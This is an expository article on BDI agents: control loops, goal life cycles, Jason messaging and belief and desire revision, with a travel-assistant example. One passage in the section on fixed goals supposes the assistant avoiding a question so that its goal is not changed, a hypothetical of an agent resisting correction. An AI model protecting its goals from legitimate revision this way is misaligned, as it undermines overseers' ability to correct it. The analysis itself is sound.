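# Revising goals versus revising beliefs in belief-desire-intention agents

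## The parts of a BDI agent

A belief-desire-intention agent, or BDI agent, is a computer program (or a formal model of one) that separately represents what it takes to be true (its beliefs), what it wants (its desires) and what it has committed itself to doing (its intentions). The design comes from a philosophical theory of human planning. Engineers have since used it to sequence aircraft for landing, diagnose faults on the space shuttle and simulate air combat. Such an agent can learn from new information that it is wrong about the world, and its program contains a step that corrects the error. Because its desires are separate from its beliefs, this raises the question of whether anyone can also show it that it wants the wrong thing.

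A travel assistant is a program that plans and books trips. Suppose a customer in Brussels is giving a talk in Vienna at ten on Friday morning, and the assistant's timetable lists a night train leaving on Wednesday. If the timetable is out of date, a notice from the railway can correct it. Suppose the assistant also wants the lowest possible fare, regardless of how the trip affects the customer's sleep, and the customer thinks this is a bad thing to want. It is much less clear what notice the customer could send to correct that, because a wish for a low fare is not a claim that a timetable could contradict.

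### Belief, desire, goal, intention and norm

A *belief* is something the agent takes to be true of the world. The assistant can believe that the night train runs on Wednesdays even if the railway withdrew the train last month. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) avoid the word "knowledge" because a system's beliefs only have to describe the likely state of its surroundings, and may rest on assumptions that sometimes fail, such as that a sensor is accurate.

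A *desire* is a state of affairs the agent wants. An agent can have desires that conflict or are impossible to achieve without malfunctioning. The assistant wants the customer to pay under €100 and to leave after work on Thursday, but the only Thursday-evening connection is a €310 flight. It might also want a direct daytime train, though it believes that none exists.

A *goal* is a desire that the agent has chosen to pursue. Unlike desires, goals must be consistent with one another, and the agent must believe they are achievable. The assistant might adopt the goal of getting the customer to Vienna on time and for under €100, and drop the desire for a Thursday departure.

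An *intention* is a goal or plan to which the agent has committed itself, such as taking Wednesday's night train. *Practical Reasoning Agents*, the lecture slides for the textbook *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems*, quotes the philosopher Michael Bratman on how intentions differ from desires. His desire to play basketball one afternoon is "merely a potential influencer of my conduct" and has to compete with other desires. Once he intends to play, the matter is settled and he normally stops weighing it. Commitment also changes what the agent thinks about next. Once the assistant has settled on the night train, it looks for a free berth, ignores flights that clash with it, and books the hotel from Thursday on the assumption that the customer will be there.

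Believing that something will happen is different from aiming at it, even when it follows from one's own plan. The standard example is a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and believes that it always involves pain, but does not intend the pain. Similarly, the assistant can foresee that a Wednesday departure will make the customer miss choir practice without having that as a goal.

A *norm* is a standard of conduct that comes from a group, role or authority and tells the agent what it ought to do. For example, the customer's employer has a rule that staff travel by rail within Europe. *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals* (Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, 2002) separates norms from desires by their origin. Desires arise inside the agent, while norms come with its membership of a group or its role in one. The paper also treats obligations separately. An obligation binds the agent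 to a particular party and usually follows from something the agent did. For example, ordering a book creates an obligation to pay the bookseller. An agent can have beliefs about a norm, but the norm is not itself a belief. The assistant could describe the rail rule perfectly and still book the flight if its desires outweighed the rule.

### Final and instrumental goals

Whichever of these terms applies, a goal can be final or instrumental. An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it believes that doing so serves another goal. Reserving a berth is instrumental to being on the train, which is instrumental to being in Vienna on Friday.

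People often choose a goal first and decide how to achieve it later. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) gives the example of someone who decides to pick up a book at a shop and postpones choosing a route and a credit card. BDI programs work in much the same way. A plan contains subgoals, and the program finds a plan for each subgoal when it reaches it, which produces a stack with the original goal at the bottom.

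The distinction matters for the opening question because the same want can be of either kind. Suppose two assistants both look for the cheapest fare. The first does so because it aims to suit the customer and believes that the customer is short of money. If it learns that the employer is paying, it stops caring about the fare. The second wants low fares for their own sake, so it keeps looking for them after hearing the same news. Before they hear it, the two may book identical tickets. So when an argument appears to have changed what an agent wants, it may only have corrected a belief about how to get something else.

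### The control loop

A BDI agent repeats a short cycle. In the version from *Practical Reasoning Agents*, the program starts with initial beliefs and intentions, then repeats the steps below indefinitely. B, D and I stand for the current beliefs, desires and intentions.

| Step | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | the environment | a percept, ρ |
| Revise beliefs: B := brf(B, ρ) | beliefs, percept | beliefs |
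| Generate options: D := options(B, I) | beliefs, intentions | desires |
| Filter: I := filter(B, D, I) | beliefs, desires, intentions | intentions |
| Choose a plan: π := plan(B, I) | beliefs, intentions | a plan, π |
| Act: execute(π) | the plan | nothing inside the agent; it changes the world |

Suppose the railway announces that it has cancelled Wednesday's night train. The announcement is the agent's percept. The belief revision function, *brf*, takes the old beliefs and the percept and returns a set of beliefs in which the train no longer runs. The option generation function then generates new options, such as a Wednesday coach for €60 and a Thursday-morning train for €95. The filter compares these with each other and with the agent's existing intentions, and selects the Thursday train, which the agent commits to taking. The planning step turns that commitment into actions, such as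 buying the ticket and moving a Thursday meeting, and the last step carries them out. In more careful versions of the loop, the agent takes in a new percept after every action, replans if the old plan no longer works, and uses a commitment strategy to decide when it must drop an intention.

The second and third rows of the table show that beliefs and desires are updated differently. The function *brf* takes the old beliefs as one of its inputs and corrects them. The function *options* computes a new set of desires on each pass, without taking the old ones as an input. The assistant's desires therefore change when the train disappears, but no step checks whether the old desires were mistaken. The preference for low fares is in the code of *options* or *filter*, which a designer wrote and the loop does not change.

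Rao and Georgeff gave a reason for the asymmetry in 1995. A system has to store its beliefs, because one look at the environment never reveals all of it and the system must piece the picture together over time. It could generate its objectives on the spot, by a function, and store nothing. (The interpreter that they then present does store desires, and at the end of each cycle it deletes the ones the agent has achieved or can no longer achieve.)

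The loop also has no variable for goals. The agent both chooses among desires and commits to the choice inside the filter. Agiollo and Omicini's recent survey, *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), likewise describes a filter that turns desires directly into intentions. The loop has no norms either. Dignum and colleagues propose an extension with two stages, the first producing goals from desires, norms and obligations, and the second turning those goals into intentions. De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan (2020) left designs with obligations out of their survey, *BDI Agent Architectures*, on the grounds that these go beyond Bratman's original conception.

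### Where the design came from

That conception dates from Bratman's 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. Bratman argued that intentions are partial plans to which a person is committed, and that they shape later reasoning in a way that beliefs and desires alone do not. Most philosophers at the time thought that an intention was just some combination of beliefs and desires.

A year later Bratman and colleagues turned the theory into a design for a machine, which became known as IRMA, the Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture. They objected that planning programs assumed the world would not change while they searched for a way to reach a given end. They also thought decision theory, which requires an agent to weigh all its alternatives, was little help when the weighing takes so long that the alternatives change. Their solution was to use the agent's existing plans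 to limit how much it deliberates. IRMA has separate stores for beliefs, desires, intentions and a library of known recipes for action. A means-end reasoner proposes ways of completing the plans already adopted, and an opportunity analyser proposes options when the surroundings change. A quick filter then removes most options that clash with current plans before the slower process of deliberation starts. The paper ends with a list of five procedures that a builder would still have to supply, including one for monitoring plans when beliefs change but none for changing desires.

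Rao and Georgeff, at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, set out the logic of BDI agents in 1991. Programs developed alongside it, including the Procedural Reasoning System, one of the first, and its successor, dMARS. OASIS, an air-traffic system on trial at Sydney airport in 1995, ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, including one for each arriving aircraft. In Rao and Georgeff's description, an aircraft agent's beliefs cover the possible winds, its desires are the flight paths that reach the airport at the assigned time, and its intentions are the best of those paths in fuel use and aircraft performance.

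The programs never ran the logic directly, because proving theorems in it takes far too long. Rao (1996) observed that implemented systems tended to store beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures, and introduced the language AgentSpeak(L) to try to close the gap between theory and practice. Jason, JACK, 3APL, 2APL, GOAL and Jadex belong to the same family of languages. Programmers using these languages mostly write rules that consist of a trigger, a condition on the agent's beliefs, and a list of steps. For example, the travel assistant might have a rule that when it gets a new goal of reaching a city and believes that a night train goes there, it reserves a berth and then books a hotel.

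### The missing operator for desire

For all its name, the founding logic of BDI agents has no symbol for desire. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, use the operators BEL, GOAL and INTEND. Each gets its meaning from a set of possible worlds, and each world is a tree whose branches are the courses of action still open. The definition for goals runs:

GOAL(φ) holds in world w at time t if and only if φ holds at t in every world that is goal-accessible from w at t.

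The other two operators work the same way with their own sets of worlds, and pruning links the three sets. Suppose the assistant does not know whether there will be a rail strike. It then has two kinds of belief-accessible world, with a strike and without, and each tree branches into train, coach and flight. Removing the branches on which the customer misses the talk leaves goal-accessible worlds. Pruning these further, to the course the assistant will actually attempt, leaves intention-accessible worlds. Every belief-accessible world must contain a goal-accessible world as a pruned version of itself, and every goal-accessible world must contain an intention-accessible one in the same way. An agent therefore cannot have a goal unless it believes that some open branch leads to it. But there may also be goal-accessible worlds that match no belief-accessible world, so an agent can believe that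 something is inevitable without having it as a goal.

In their 1991 report, Rao and Georgeff state that desires can be inconsistent with one another. They define goals as chosen desires that are consistent, and name believed achievability as one of the things that distinguish goals from desires. But their formal system represents neither the choice nor the desires that were not chosen. Dignum and colleagues call desires "the Cinderella of the BDI trinity" and write that the report "actually says nothing about desires", which is too strong, though the complaint behind it is fair.

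Later work brought back the word "desire" more than the concept. By 1995 Rao and Georgeff had replaced goal-accessible worlds with desire-accessible ones and allowed in a footnote that desires may be mutually incompatible, but they kept the axiom that makes desires consistent. The textbook slides have an operator written "Des" but explain its axioms in terms of goals. De Silva and colleagues write "goals (desires)" as if the two were the same. They note that goals in the programming languages work more like the desires of the logics, since an agent adopts a goal but the control loop usually determines when to achieve it. They add that in languages that describe a goal as a state to bring about, an agent's goals need not be consistent with each other. Readers therefore have to check which of the two an author means.

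There are technical reasons for the neglect of desires. The logic of goals rests on two axioms, D and K. Axiom D, GOAL(φ) → ¬GOAL(¬φ), rules out contradictory goals, so an operator for desire has to give it up. Axiom K closes goals under implication. Dignum and colleagues show that when K is applied to desires, together with a standard rule of inference, it turns a desire for φ and a desire for ψ into a desire for both at once. A researcher who wants to spend time with the family and wants to finish a paper would then want to do both at the same time. They suggest describing desires as states to have reached, such as having finished the paper, so that combining them is harmless. If the desires contradict each other, K makes the agent desire everything, so they suggest a separate operator for each context, with consistency required only within a context. They also rank worlds, placing one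 above another if it satisfies every desire the other does and at least one more.

Even after this repair, the desire operator has almost no connection with belief. Dignum and colleagues find no straightforward axiom linking the two, apart from introspective ones, such as that an agent that desires something believes that it desires it. A goal, by contrast, requires the agent to believe that some available course of action leads to it. When the assistant learns that the night train no longer runs on any day, it must drop the goal of putting the customer on that train, though it may still want there to be a night train.

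## What it means for a goal to be fixed

The leftover desire for a night train looks fixed, since the news that ended the goal did nothing to the desire. But people who call an agent's goals fixed can mean any of four things:

- No running process writes to the goals.
- The rules of revision leave the goals alone when beliefs change.
- Rationality gives no ground for changing the goals.
- The agent would resist an attempt to change them.

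Each of these four claims can be true of the travel assistant when the other three are false, but they are easy to confuse. A designer might find that nothing in a program overwrites its objective and wrongly conclude that the agent will defend that objective.

Suppose the designer hard-coded the preference for low fares as a shortcut, because most customers are short of money. The designer's own rules for how the assistant ought to revise its wants say that it should drop the preference when it learns that an employer is paying, but nobody has programmed those rules yet. The preference is fixed only in the sense that no step in the program changes it. There is a good reason to drop it, and the assistant will do nothing to stop the designer from editing the code.

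Now suppose the preference is a setting that the customer can adjust while the program runs, and no rule connects it to the assistant's beliefs. The customer has carelessly set it to prefer the coach to the train, the train to the flight, and the flight to the coach. Most theories of rationality count circular preferences as a fault, and the assistant still accepts new settings. The preference is fixed only in the sense that changes in the assistant's beliefs do not change it.

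A preference for window seats over aisle seats is probably beyond rational criticism. The assistant could still have a rule that reverses the preference whenever it comes to believe that a new month has begun, and it could follow the rule without resistance.

Resistance can also exist by itself. Suppose the assistant has a sensible rule that makes fares matter less whenever it comes to believe the customer is tired, but it avoids asking how the customer slept. By not asking, it protects a goal that its own program would otherwise change for a good reason.

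We can determine whether anything modifies an agent's goals by reading its code. To assess the other claims, we need postulates for goal revision, a view on whether reason can judge a final goal, and evidence of what the agent does when someone tries to change its goals.

### The life cycle of a goal

*On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2010) states that goals are "specified at design time, and do not change during execution". Only a goal's status changes, as the agent adopts the goal, pursues it, perhaps sets it aside for a while, and eventually achieves it or gives it up.

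One classification has three types of goal. An *achieve* goal has a success condition and a failure condition, and the agent keeps making plans until one of them is true. A *perform* goal is a task, and it succeeds when a plan for the task finishes. An agent with three copies of the same perform goal does the task three times, whereas with three copies of an achieve goal it may need to do the work only once. A *maintain* goal is a condition to keep true. When the agent finds that the condition is false, or predicts that it soon will be, it adopts an achieve goal to restore or protect it.

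*Operational Behaviour for Executing, Suspending, and Aborting Goals in BDI Agent Systems*, a longer paper by the same group, describes four states a goal can be in. A goal the agent has decided to consider starts as Pending, with no plan running for it. Activating an achieve or perform goal makes it Active, and the agent looks for a plan and runs it. If the plan fails, the agent looks for another, and if it finds none, it drops the goal. Activating a maintain goal moves it to Waiting, where the agent only watches the goal's condition. A Suspended goal is one the agent has set aside but kept, with a condition for reconsidering it.

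A goal can leave the cycle from any state, either because it succeeds or fails or because the agent drops or aborts it. When the agent drops a goal, it discards the goal immediately. When it aborts a goal whose plan is under way, it first runs a clean-up procedure. For example, the travel assistant might cancel a berth it had reserved.

In an example of the cycle, a robot called Alpha is looking for survivors of an air crash. Searching its assigned area is a perform goal, which stays Active until Alpha finds someone with a broken leg. Alpha then suspends the search and adopts the achieve goal of getting the survivor to the base. This takes two robots, so Alpha calls Bravo. Once the survivor is at the base, that goal has succeeded and Alpha resumes the search. Later Bravo asks for help with a second survivor but gets the person to the base before Alpha arrives, so Alpha aborts its goal of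 helping. Throughout, Alpha also has the maintain goal of keeping its battery charged. With 30 minutes of charge left and a journey of at least 15 minutes back to the search area, it decides to recharge before finishing the search. A prototype of about 700 lines of Prolog ran this scenario.

Alpha's beliefs about survivors, other robots and its battery drive these moves, and none of the moves changes what any of the goals is. But the claim that goals are static is weaker than it sounds, because no goal could ever change under the model's way of counting goals. If Alpha had to take a survivor to a road instead of the base, this would count as dropping one goal and adopting another. The designer also can't have known who the survivors would be, and so specifies in advance a kind of goal, with a blank for the survivor.

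The model also does not specify where goals come from. Thangarajah and colleagues mention commitments to other agents, the agent's own motivations and the steps of a running plan as sources, but they treat how an agent generates goals from desires as outside the paper's scope. An agent could therefore acquire many new goals and still have static goals in their sense.

### What the standard loop keeps fixed

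The standard control loop recomputes desires on every pass, so they do not last long enough to be fixed. The plan library stays fixed, and so does the option generation function, *options*, which maps each combination of beliefs and intentions to a set of desires.

New information can change the assistant's desires only by changing the beliefs or intentions that *options* takes as input. Suppose the railway cancels the Wednesday night train, and the assistant begins to want a seat on the Thursday morning train. An hour later, before the assistant has committed to anything, the railway reinstates the night train. If the assistant's beliefs and intentions are now the same as before the cancellation, *options* returns the same desires as it did then, and the assistant no longer wants the Thursday seat.

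The same structure limits how far new facts can resolve a disagreement between two agents. Suppose two assistants have the same beliefs about Friday's trip and no intentions yet, but one wants the €60 coach and the other the €310 flight. Their option generation functions must differ. New facts might lead both to want the same ticket, for example if they learn that a coach strike has left the flight as the only option. But their functions would still differ, so they could disagree again about the next trip. This kind of agent can therefore change its desires, but the way it gets them from its beliefs is fixed.

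Other models store goals and update them. Leask, Alechina and Logan, in *A Computationally Grounded Model for Goal Processing in BDI Agents*, give this rule for the agent's goals in each cycle:

G′ = ((G ∪ G⁺) \ G⁻) \ B′

Here G is the old set of goals, G⁺ is the set of goals that users or other agents have asked the agent to adopt, G⁻ is the set they have asked it to drop, and B′ is the updated set of beliefs. Subtracting B′ removes any goal that the agent believes is already achieved. Suppose the assistant's goals are to get the customer to Vienna and to reserve a berth. If the customer asks it to book a hotel and forget the berth, its goals become getting the customer to Vienna and booking a hotel. If it then learns that the employer has already booked the hotel, only the goal of getting the customer to Vienna remains.

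Goals in this model can change while the agent runs, but only within limits that someone set beforehand. Every goal in G⁺ must come from a given set of possible goals, and the agent must already have at least one plan for each possible goal. The agent also has a preference ordering over courses of action, which determines whether it will pursue a newly adopted goal when it cannot achieve all its goals. The ordering can depend on beliefs, so the assistant might prefer trains in general but flights during a rail strike. But Leask and colleagues assume that a developer supplies the ordering, including how it depends on beliefs, and no step in the cycle rewrites it.

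### Beliefs and goals in AgentSpeak

A program in Rao's AgentSpeak consists of initial beliefs and a library of plans. The plans generate the agent's options, so there is no separate step for this. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of an agent that goes to concerts. One of its plans has a trigger (the agent comes to believe that an artist is playing at a venue), a context (the agent likes the artist) and a body (the new goal of booking tickets). When the trigger occurs and the context is true, the agent acquires the goal.

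In the original language, a plan's context can test only beliefs. The agent's liking for an artist therefore has to be stored as a belief, though most people would call it a desire or something like one. Anything that can write to the agent's beliefs can change which artists it likes, and so which tickets it tries to buy.

In Jason, the open-source interpreter for an extended version of AgentSpeak, an agent's beliefs can change through perception, messages from other agents, and steps in its own plans that add or delete a belief as a mental note. In *Automating Belief Revision for AgentSpeak*, Alechina, Bordini and colleagues (2006) found that Jason did not check these additions for consistency, so its default agent did not do belief revision in the strict sense. Unless the programmer took care, an agent could end up believing both that the night train runs and that it does not. Programmers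 could replace the default updating function with a better one, and the paper proposes an efficient algorithm for this.

*Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak* (Bordini and Hübner, 2010) defines what it means for a Jason agent to intend or desire a state. The agent *intends* a state if that state is an achievement goal in one of its intentions, which are stacks of partly completed plans. It *desires* a state if it intends that state, or if a goal to achieve it is in the event queue, waiting for the agent to choose a plan.

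Braubach and Pokahr, in *Representing Long-Term and Interest BDI Goals*, complain that goals in AgentSpeak and its predecessor, the Procedural Reasoning System, are short-lived events that serve only to trigger plans. In the Procedural Reasoning System, a goal is over once the agent runs out of plans for it. This leaves no room for a lasting desire that the agent can do nothing about. Braubach and Pokahr propose adding "interest goals", which an agent keeps without acting on them; their example is wanting one's football team to win.

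A Jason agent can also drop goals, through built-in actions that a programmer writes into its plans. Bordini and Hübner specify four of them:

- `.drop_desire` removes a goal from both the queue and the intentions, without treating the removal as a failure.
- `.drop_intention` does the same for goals the agent already intends, but leaves alone those still waiting for a plan.
- `.succeed_goal` makes the agent proceed as if it had reached the goal, so a plan that needed the goal moves on to its next step.
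- `.fail_goal` makes the agent proceed as if the attempt had failed, which triggers a contingency plan if the programmer wrote one.

A new belief can trigger a plan that changes the agent's goals. For example, the customer's assistant might drop the goal of reserving a berth when it learns that the talk has moved online, because the programmer foresaw that case and wrote a plan for it.

### Messages and the acceptance test

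Another agent can change a Jason agent's beliefs, goals and plans by sending it a message. Each message has a sender, a type and some content. The main types that change the receiver are these:

| Message | Example | Effect on the receiver, if it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| `tell` | The railway sends "the night train runs on Wednesday" | Adds the belief, labelled with the sender as its source |
| `untell` | The railway withdraws the statement | Removes the railway as a source, and removes the belief if it has no other source |
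| `achieve` | The customer sends "hotel booked in Vienna" | Adds a new goal to the queue of events |
| `unachieve` | The customer withdraws the request | Drops the goal |
| `tellHow` | The employer sends a plan for booking rail travel | Adds the plan to the plan library |
| `untellHow` | The employer withdraws the plan | Deletes the plan from the library |

The message must first pass an acceptance test, a function called *SocAcc* (for "socially acceptable") that the programmer supplies. It takes the sender, type and content, and returns true or false. If it returns false, the agent discards the message. Vieira and colleagues suggest that the function might check whether the sender of a `tell` message is a relevant source of information, and whether the sender of an `achieve` message has enough power over the receiver or the receiver wants to do the sender a favour.

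An `achieve` message therefore gives the agent a goal but no reason for it. In the original AgentSpeak, an agent could start something new only when its beliefs changed. With `achieve`, the goal goes straight into the queue and no belief has to change. The customer may want a hotel because the last tram leaves before the conference dinner ends, but the message has no place for that reason. The customer would have to send it separately, as a `tell`, and the assistant would use the same test to decide whether to accept the request even if the reason never arrived.

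Even after the test is passed, whether the agent acts depends on its plan library, as Vieira and colleagues point out. A plan for the requested goal can be to drop the goal, or to reply that the agent will not take it on. In the lecture slides *Communication in Jason*, Williams includes an agent that refuses every call for bids from the agent it recognises as the organiser. A programmer could also make the assistant insist on a reason, by writing a plan for booking hotels whose context requires the belief that the customer will be out late. The assistant would then be checking for one fact that the programmer chose in advance, rather than weighing an argument.

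The source labels give programmers finer control over what others can change. Vieira and colleagues describe a plan that applies only if the agent has itself perceived a drowning person, so a passer-by's report is not enough. Similarly, the concert-goer's programmer could require that a liking for an artist carry the label *self*, which marks beliefs that the agent created. A `tell` message about the agent's musical tastes would then add a belief but would not lead the agent to buy tickets.

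`tellHow` goes further than the other messages because it changes the plan library, which the standard loop keeps fixed. Suppose the employer sends the assistant a plan that is triggered by the belief that the customer has arrived in a city, and whose body is the goal of booking a guided tour. As with the earlier messages, the assistant accepts the plan if it trusts the source. Every later arrival then gives the assistant a goal that its designer never thought of, so the message has changed how the assistant gets goals from beliefs. An agent's own plans can also make such changes, using Jason's built-in actions `.add_plan` and `.remove_plan`.

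A new plan does not replace the old ones, though. If several plans suit the same event, a selection function picks one, and it may never pick the new one. Other selection functions choose which message to read, which event to handle and which intention to work on next. Vieira and colleagues note that the programmer defines all these functions and the acceptance test at design time, and that they "do not (in principle) change at run time". The qualification is needed because programmers can write these functions in Java and could make them depend on almost anything. But neither AgentSpeak nor Jason has a built-in step for evaluating whether a goal is worth having.

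The table below lists write access in a Jason agent. The last two rows add the content of a goal in Thangarajah and colleagues' goal life cycle and the option generation function of the standard loop.

| Component | Who can write to it | When | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Sensors; other agents, with `tell` and `untell`; the agent's own plans | While the agent runs | A percept; a message that passes the acceptance test; a step in a plan |
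| Goals waiting for a plan | Other agents, with `achieve` and `unachieve`; the agent's own plans | While the agent runs | A message that passes the acceptance test; a step in a plan |
| Intentions | The interpreter; the agent's own plans, with actions such as `.drop_intention` | While the agent runs | A plan that fits the event and whose context the agent believes; a step in a plan |
| Plan library | The programmer; other agents, with `tellHow` and `untellHow`; the agent's own plans | Before and while the agent runs | The programmer's judgement; a message that passes the acceptance test; a step in a plan |
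| Selection functions and acceptance test | The programmer | Before the agent runs | The programmer's judgement |
| Content of a goal (life cycle) | The designer | Before the agent runs | The designer's judgement |
| Option generation function (standard loop) | The designer | Before the agent runs | The designer's judgement |

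## Revising a belief and revising a desire as formal operations

Write access determines who can change an agent's beliefs or goals, but not what a rational agent would change them to. The standard theory for beliefs is AGM, a set of rules published in 1985 and named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* traces AGM partly to earlier work by Alchourrón and Makinson on how legal codes change, and the entry's July 2026 revision still describes AGM as the dominant theory. Theories of desire revision are newer and fewer. Several copy AGM's form, which makes it easy to see where they have to depart from it.

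### Three beliefs and a cancelled train

Suppose the travel assistant believes three things about Wednesday's night train:

- *p*: The timetable is up to date.
- *q*: The timetable lists a night train on Wednesday.
- *p ∧ q → r*: If the timetable is up to date and lists the train, the train runs.

Together these imply *r*, that the train runs. AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a *belief set*, K, which contains everything that follows logically from its members. So K contains *r*, and also "the train runs or Vienna is in Peru". No real agent believes all these consequences, so the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted a belief set as what the agent is committed to believing, whether or not it has worked it out.

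AGM has three operations on a belief set. *Expansion*, written K + φ, adds a sentence φ and whatever then follows, and removes nothing. The assistant can use it to add the news that a berth costs €60, which contradicts nothing in K. *Contraction*, K ÷ φ, removes φ and adds nothing. The assistant might contract by *r* after hearing a rumour of a cancellation, so that it believes neither *r* nor its negation. It must also remove at least one of the three sentences above, because together they imply *r*. *Revision*, K * φ, adds φ and removes enough to keep the result consistent. The assistant needs revision when the railway announces that the train does not run.

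Simply expanding K with the announcement would be a disaster. K would contain both *r* and its negation, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. The usual definition of revision, the Levi identity, therefore contracts first:

K * φ = (K ÷ ¬φ) + φ

Here φ is ¬*r*. The assistant stops believing that the train runs, and then adds that it doesn't.

Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, sets out the basic postulates for revision, which have since acquired names:

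- **Closure:** the result is a belief set.
- **Success:** the result contains φ.
- **Inclusion:** the result contains nothing that K + φ does not.
- **Vacuity:** if φ does not contradict K, revision is just expansion.
- **Consistency:** the result is consistent, unless φ is itself contradictory.
- **Extensionality:** logically equivalent sentences produce the same result.

Two further postulates require that revising by φ and ψ together give the same result as revising by φ and then expanding by ψ, as long as ψ does not contradict the result of revising by φ.

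The postulates still don't determine what the assistant should believe about the timetable. It could decide that the timetable is out of date, that it misread the listing, or that up-to-date timetables can list trains that don't run. Gärdenfors thinks it would be a mistake to expect logic to determine which. He instead orders beliefs by *epistemic entrenchment*, roughly how useful each belief is for reasoning and planning. When an agent must give up beliefs, it gives up the least entrenched first.

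The ordering has to respect logic, so a sentence can't be more entrenched than something it implies, and a conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its weaker half. Suppose the assistant has just read the listing, so *q* ranks highest, the conditional comes next, and *p* is lowest because railways often change their timetables. If nothing else supports *r*, it is only as entrenched as *p*, the weakest of the sentences that imply it. Gärdenfors reports a result by Hans Rott that gives a simple test for revision, which is to keep the beliefs that are strictly more entrenched than the one that has to go. The listing and the conditional are more entrenched than *r*, but *p* is not, so the assistant gives up *p* and concludes that its timetable is out of date.

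The news does not provide that ordering, so belief revision also depends on whoever supplies it. If a designer ranked the conditional lowest, the assistant would drop it and keep trusting its timetable. But the ordering determines only which beliefs the assistant drops to make room for the news. Under the success postulate, the assistant accepts ¬*r* whatever the ordering is.

Some later variants drop the success postulate. In Makinson's *screened revision*, an agent has core beliefs that are immune to revision, and it rejects any input that contradicts them. A designer could therefore make a belief as fixed as any desire. For example, if "the night train runs on Wednesday" were among the assistant's core beliefs, no announcement from the railway would remove it.

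The most disputed postulate, *recovery*, concerns contraction. It states that removing a belief and then adding it back restores every belief lost in the removal. In a counterexample from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. If the reader later learns from a reliable source that she had a child, recovery implies that the reader must again believe she had both a son and a daughter, which seems wrong. This hardly matters for revision, because a contraction that violates recovery can still produce, through the Levi identity, a revision that satisfies all the revision postulates.

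### Beliefs, desires, intentions, values and costs

Grant, Kraus and colleagues (2010), in *Postulates for revising BDI structures*, extend this approach from beliefs to a whole BDI agent. Their agent has five parts:

- **B**, its beliefs, which form a belief set as in AGM.
- **D**, a finite set of desires.
- **I**, its intentions. Each pairs an action with a result, such as taking a taxi with being at the airport early.
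- **v**, a value function, which gives a number, zero or more, to every set of desires.
- **c**, a cost function, which does the same for sets of actions.

The value function covers sets because the values of desires need not add up. In the paper's main example, not being hungry is worth 35 and a good meal 45, but the two together are worth only 70. The benefit of a set of intentions is then

ben(I) = v(the desires that I would satisfy) − c(the actions in I)

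A set of intentions would satisfy any desire that follows from its results together with the agent's beliefs. An agent is rational if its beliefs are consistent, it believes it can carry out each intended action, the results it aims at are consistent with each other and not already believed true, and no other permissible set of intentions has a higher benefit. If several sets tie for the highest benefit after a change, the agent picks the one that keeps the most old intentions and, if a tie remains, the smallest of those.

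For each kind of change, Grant and colleagues specify what happens to every part. These are the rules for beliefs and desires:

| Operation | Beliefs | Desires | Value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a belief | AGM revision | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Remove a belief | AGM contraction | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Add a desire *d*, with values *w* | Unchanged | *d* added | Old values for the old sets; *w* for every set that includes *d* |
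| Remove a desire *d* | Unchanged | *d* removed | Old values for the sets that remain |

Costs stay the same in all four, and the agent then chooses its intentions afresh.

Adding a belief requires only a sentence, but adding a desire also requires a list of numbers that specify what the new desire is worth in combination with each subset of the existing desires. An agent with three existing desires needs eight new numbers. Whoever adds the desire must supply these numbers, because they are not derived from the agent's beliefs. The main restriction is that a set of desires must be worth at least as much as any set it logically implies.

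### From Paris to London

In the main example, a man in Paris wants to visit a colleague in London. He has three desires: to be in London, not to be hungry and to have a good meal. Being in London is worth 1,000 by itself, and all three together are worth 1,100. The flight costs 500. He can reach the airport by bus for 20 and bring a takeaway for another 20. Or he can take a taxi, arrive early and eat well at the airport, with the taxi and meal costing 90 together.

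With the taxi, the airport meal and the flight, he satisfies all three desires, for a benefit of 1,100 − 590 = 510. With the bus, the takeaway and the flight, he doesn't get a good meal, and the benefit is 1,035 − 540 = 495. So he plans to take the taxi.

Then his colleague phones to say that she will take him to a fine restaurant in London. He now believes that if he is in London, he will have a good meal. The cheaper plan therefore satisfies all three desires, and its benefit rises to 1,100 − 540 = 560. The taxi plan is still worth 510, so he switches to the bus. (Eating at home before he leaves would also give 560; Grant and colleagues have him choose the takeaway.)

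His desires and their values are the same before and after the call, so 510 and 560 are on the same scale. The news has made him better off by 50, the amount he saves by not taking the taxi and eating at the airport. A friend who had argued him into the change of plan could point to those 50 units, and he would have to agree.

### A desire added by order

Next, his boss tells him to phone a customer and set up a meeting. The call costs 50, and a meeting satisfies none of his desires. Under his existing values, the call would lower his benefit from 560 to 510, so a rational agent would not make it.

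Grant and colleagues handle this situation with an operation that makes the ordered intention rational by adding a desire for its result. The traveller now desires the meeting, and the postulate sets the meeting's value to the combined value of all his old desires, 1,100. His new plan is the old one plus the phone call, and its benefit is 2,200 − 590 = 1,610.

The benefit has nearly tripled, but this is no evidence that he is better off for wanting the meeting. The comparison between 560 and 1,610 uses a different value function on each side:

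| Plan | Benefit by the old values | Benefit by the new values |
|---|---|---|
| Bus, takeaway and flight | 560 | 560 |
| Bus, takeaway, flight and phone call | 510 | 1,610 |

Each column compares two plans using the same values. Adding the call makes the outcome worse by 50 under the old values and better by 1,050 under the new ones. The supposed improvement from 560 to 1,610 runs diagonally across the table, from the best plan under the old values to the best plan under the new ones. Neither column measures whether changing the values was itself an improvement.

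Whoever writes the postulate also chooses the size of the increase. Grant and colleagues call the choice of value "arguably arbitrary" and note that any number will do if it makes the intention rational. A value of 50 would just cover the cost of the call and leave the benefit at 560, while a value of a million would raise the benefit to 1,000,510. If the boss had told him to phone the customer to make sure there would be no meeting, the same rule would have given him the opposite desire and the same benefit of 1,610.

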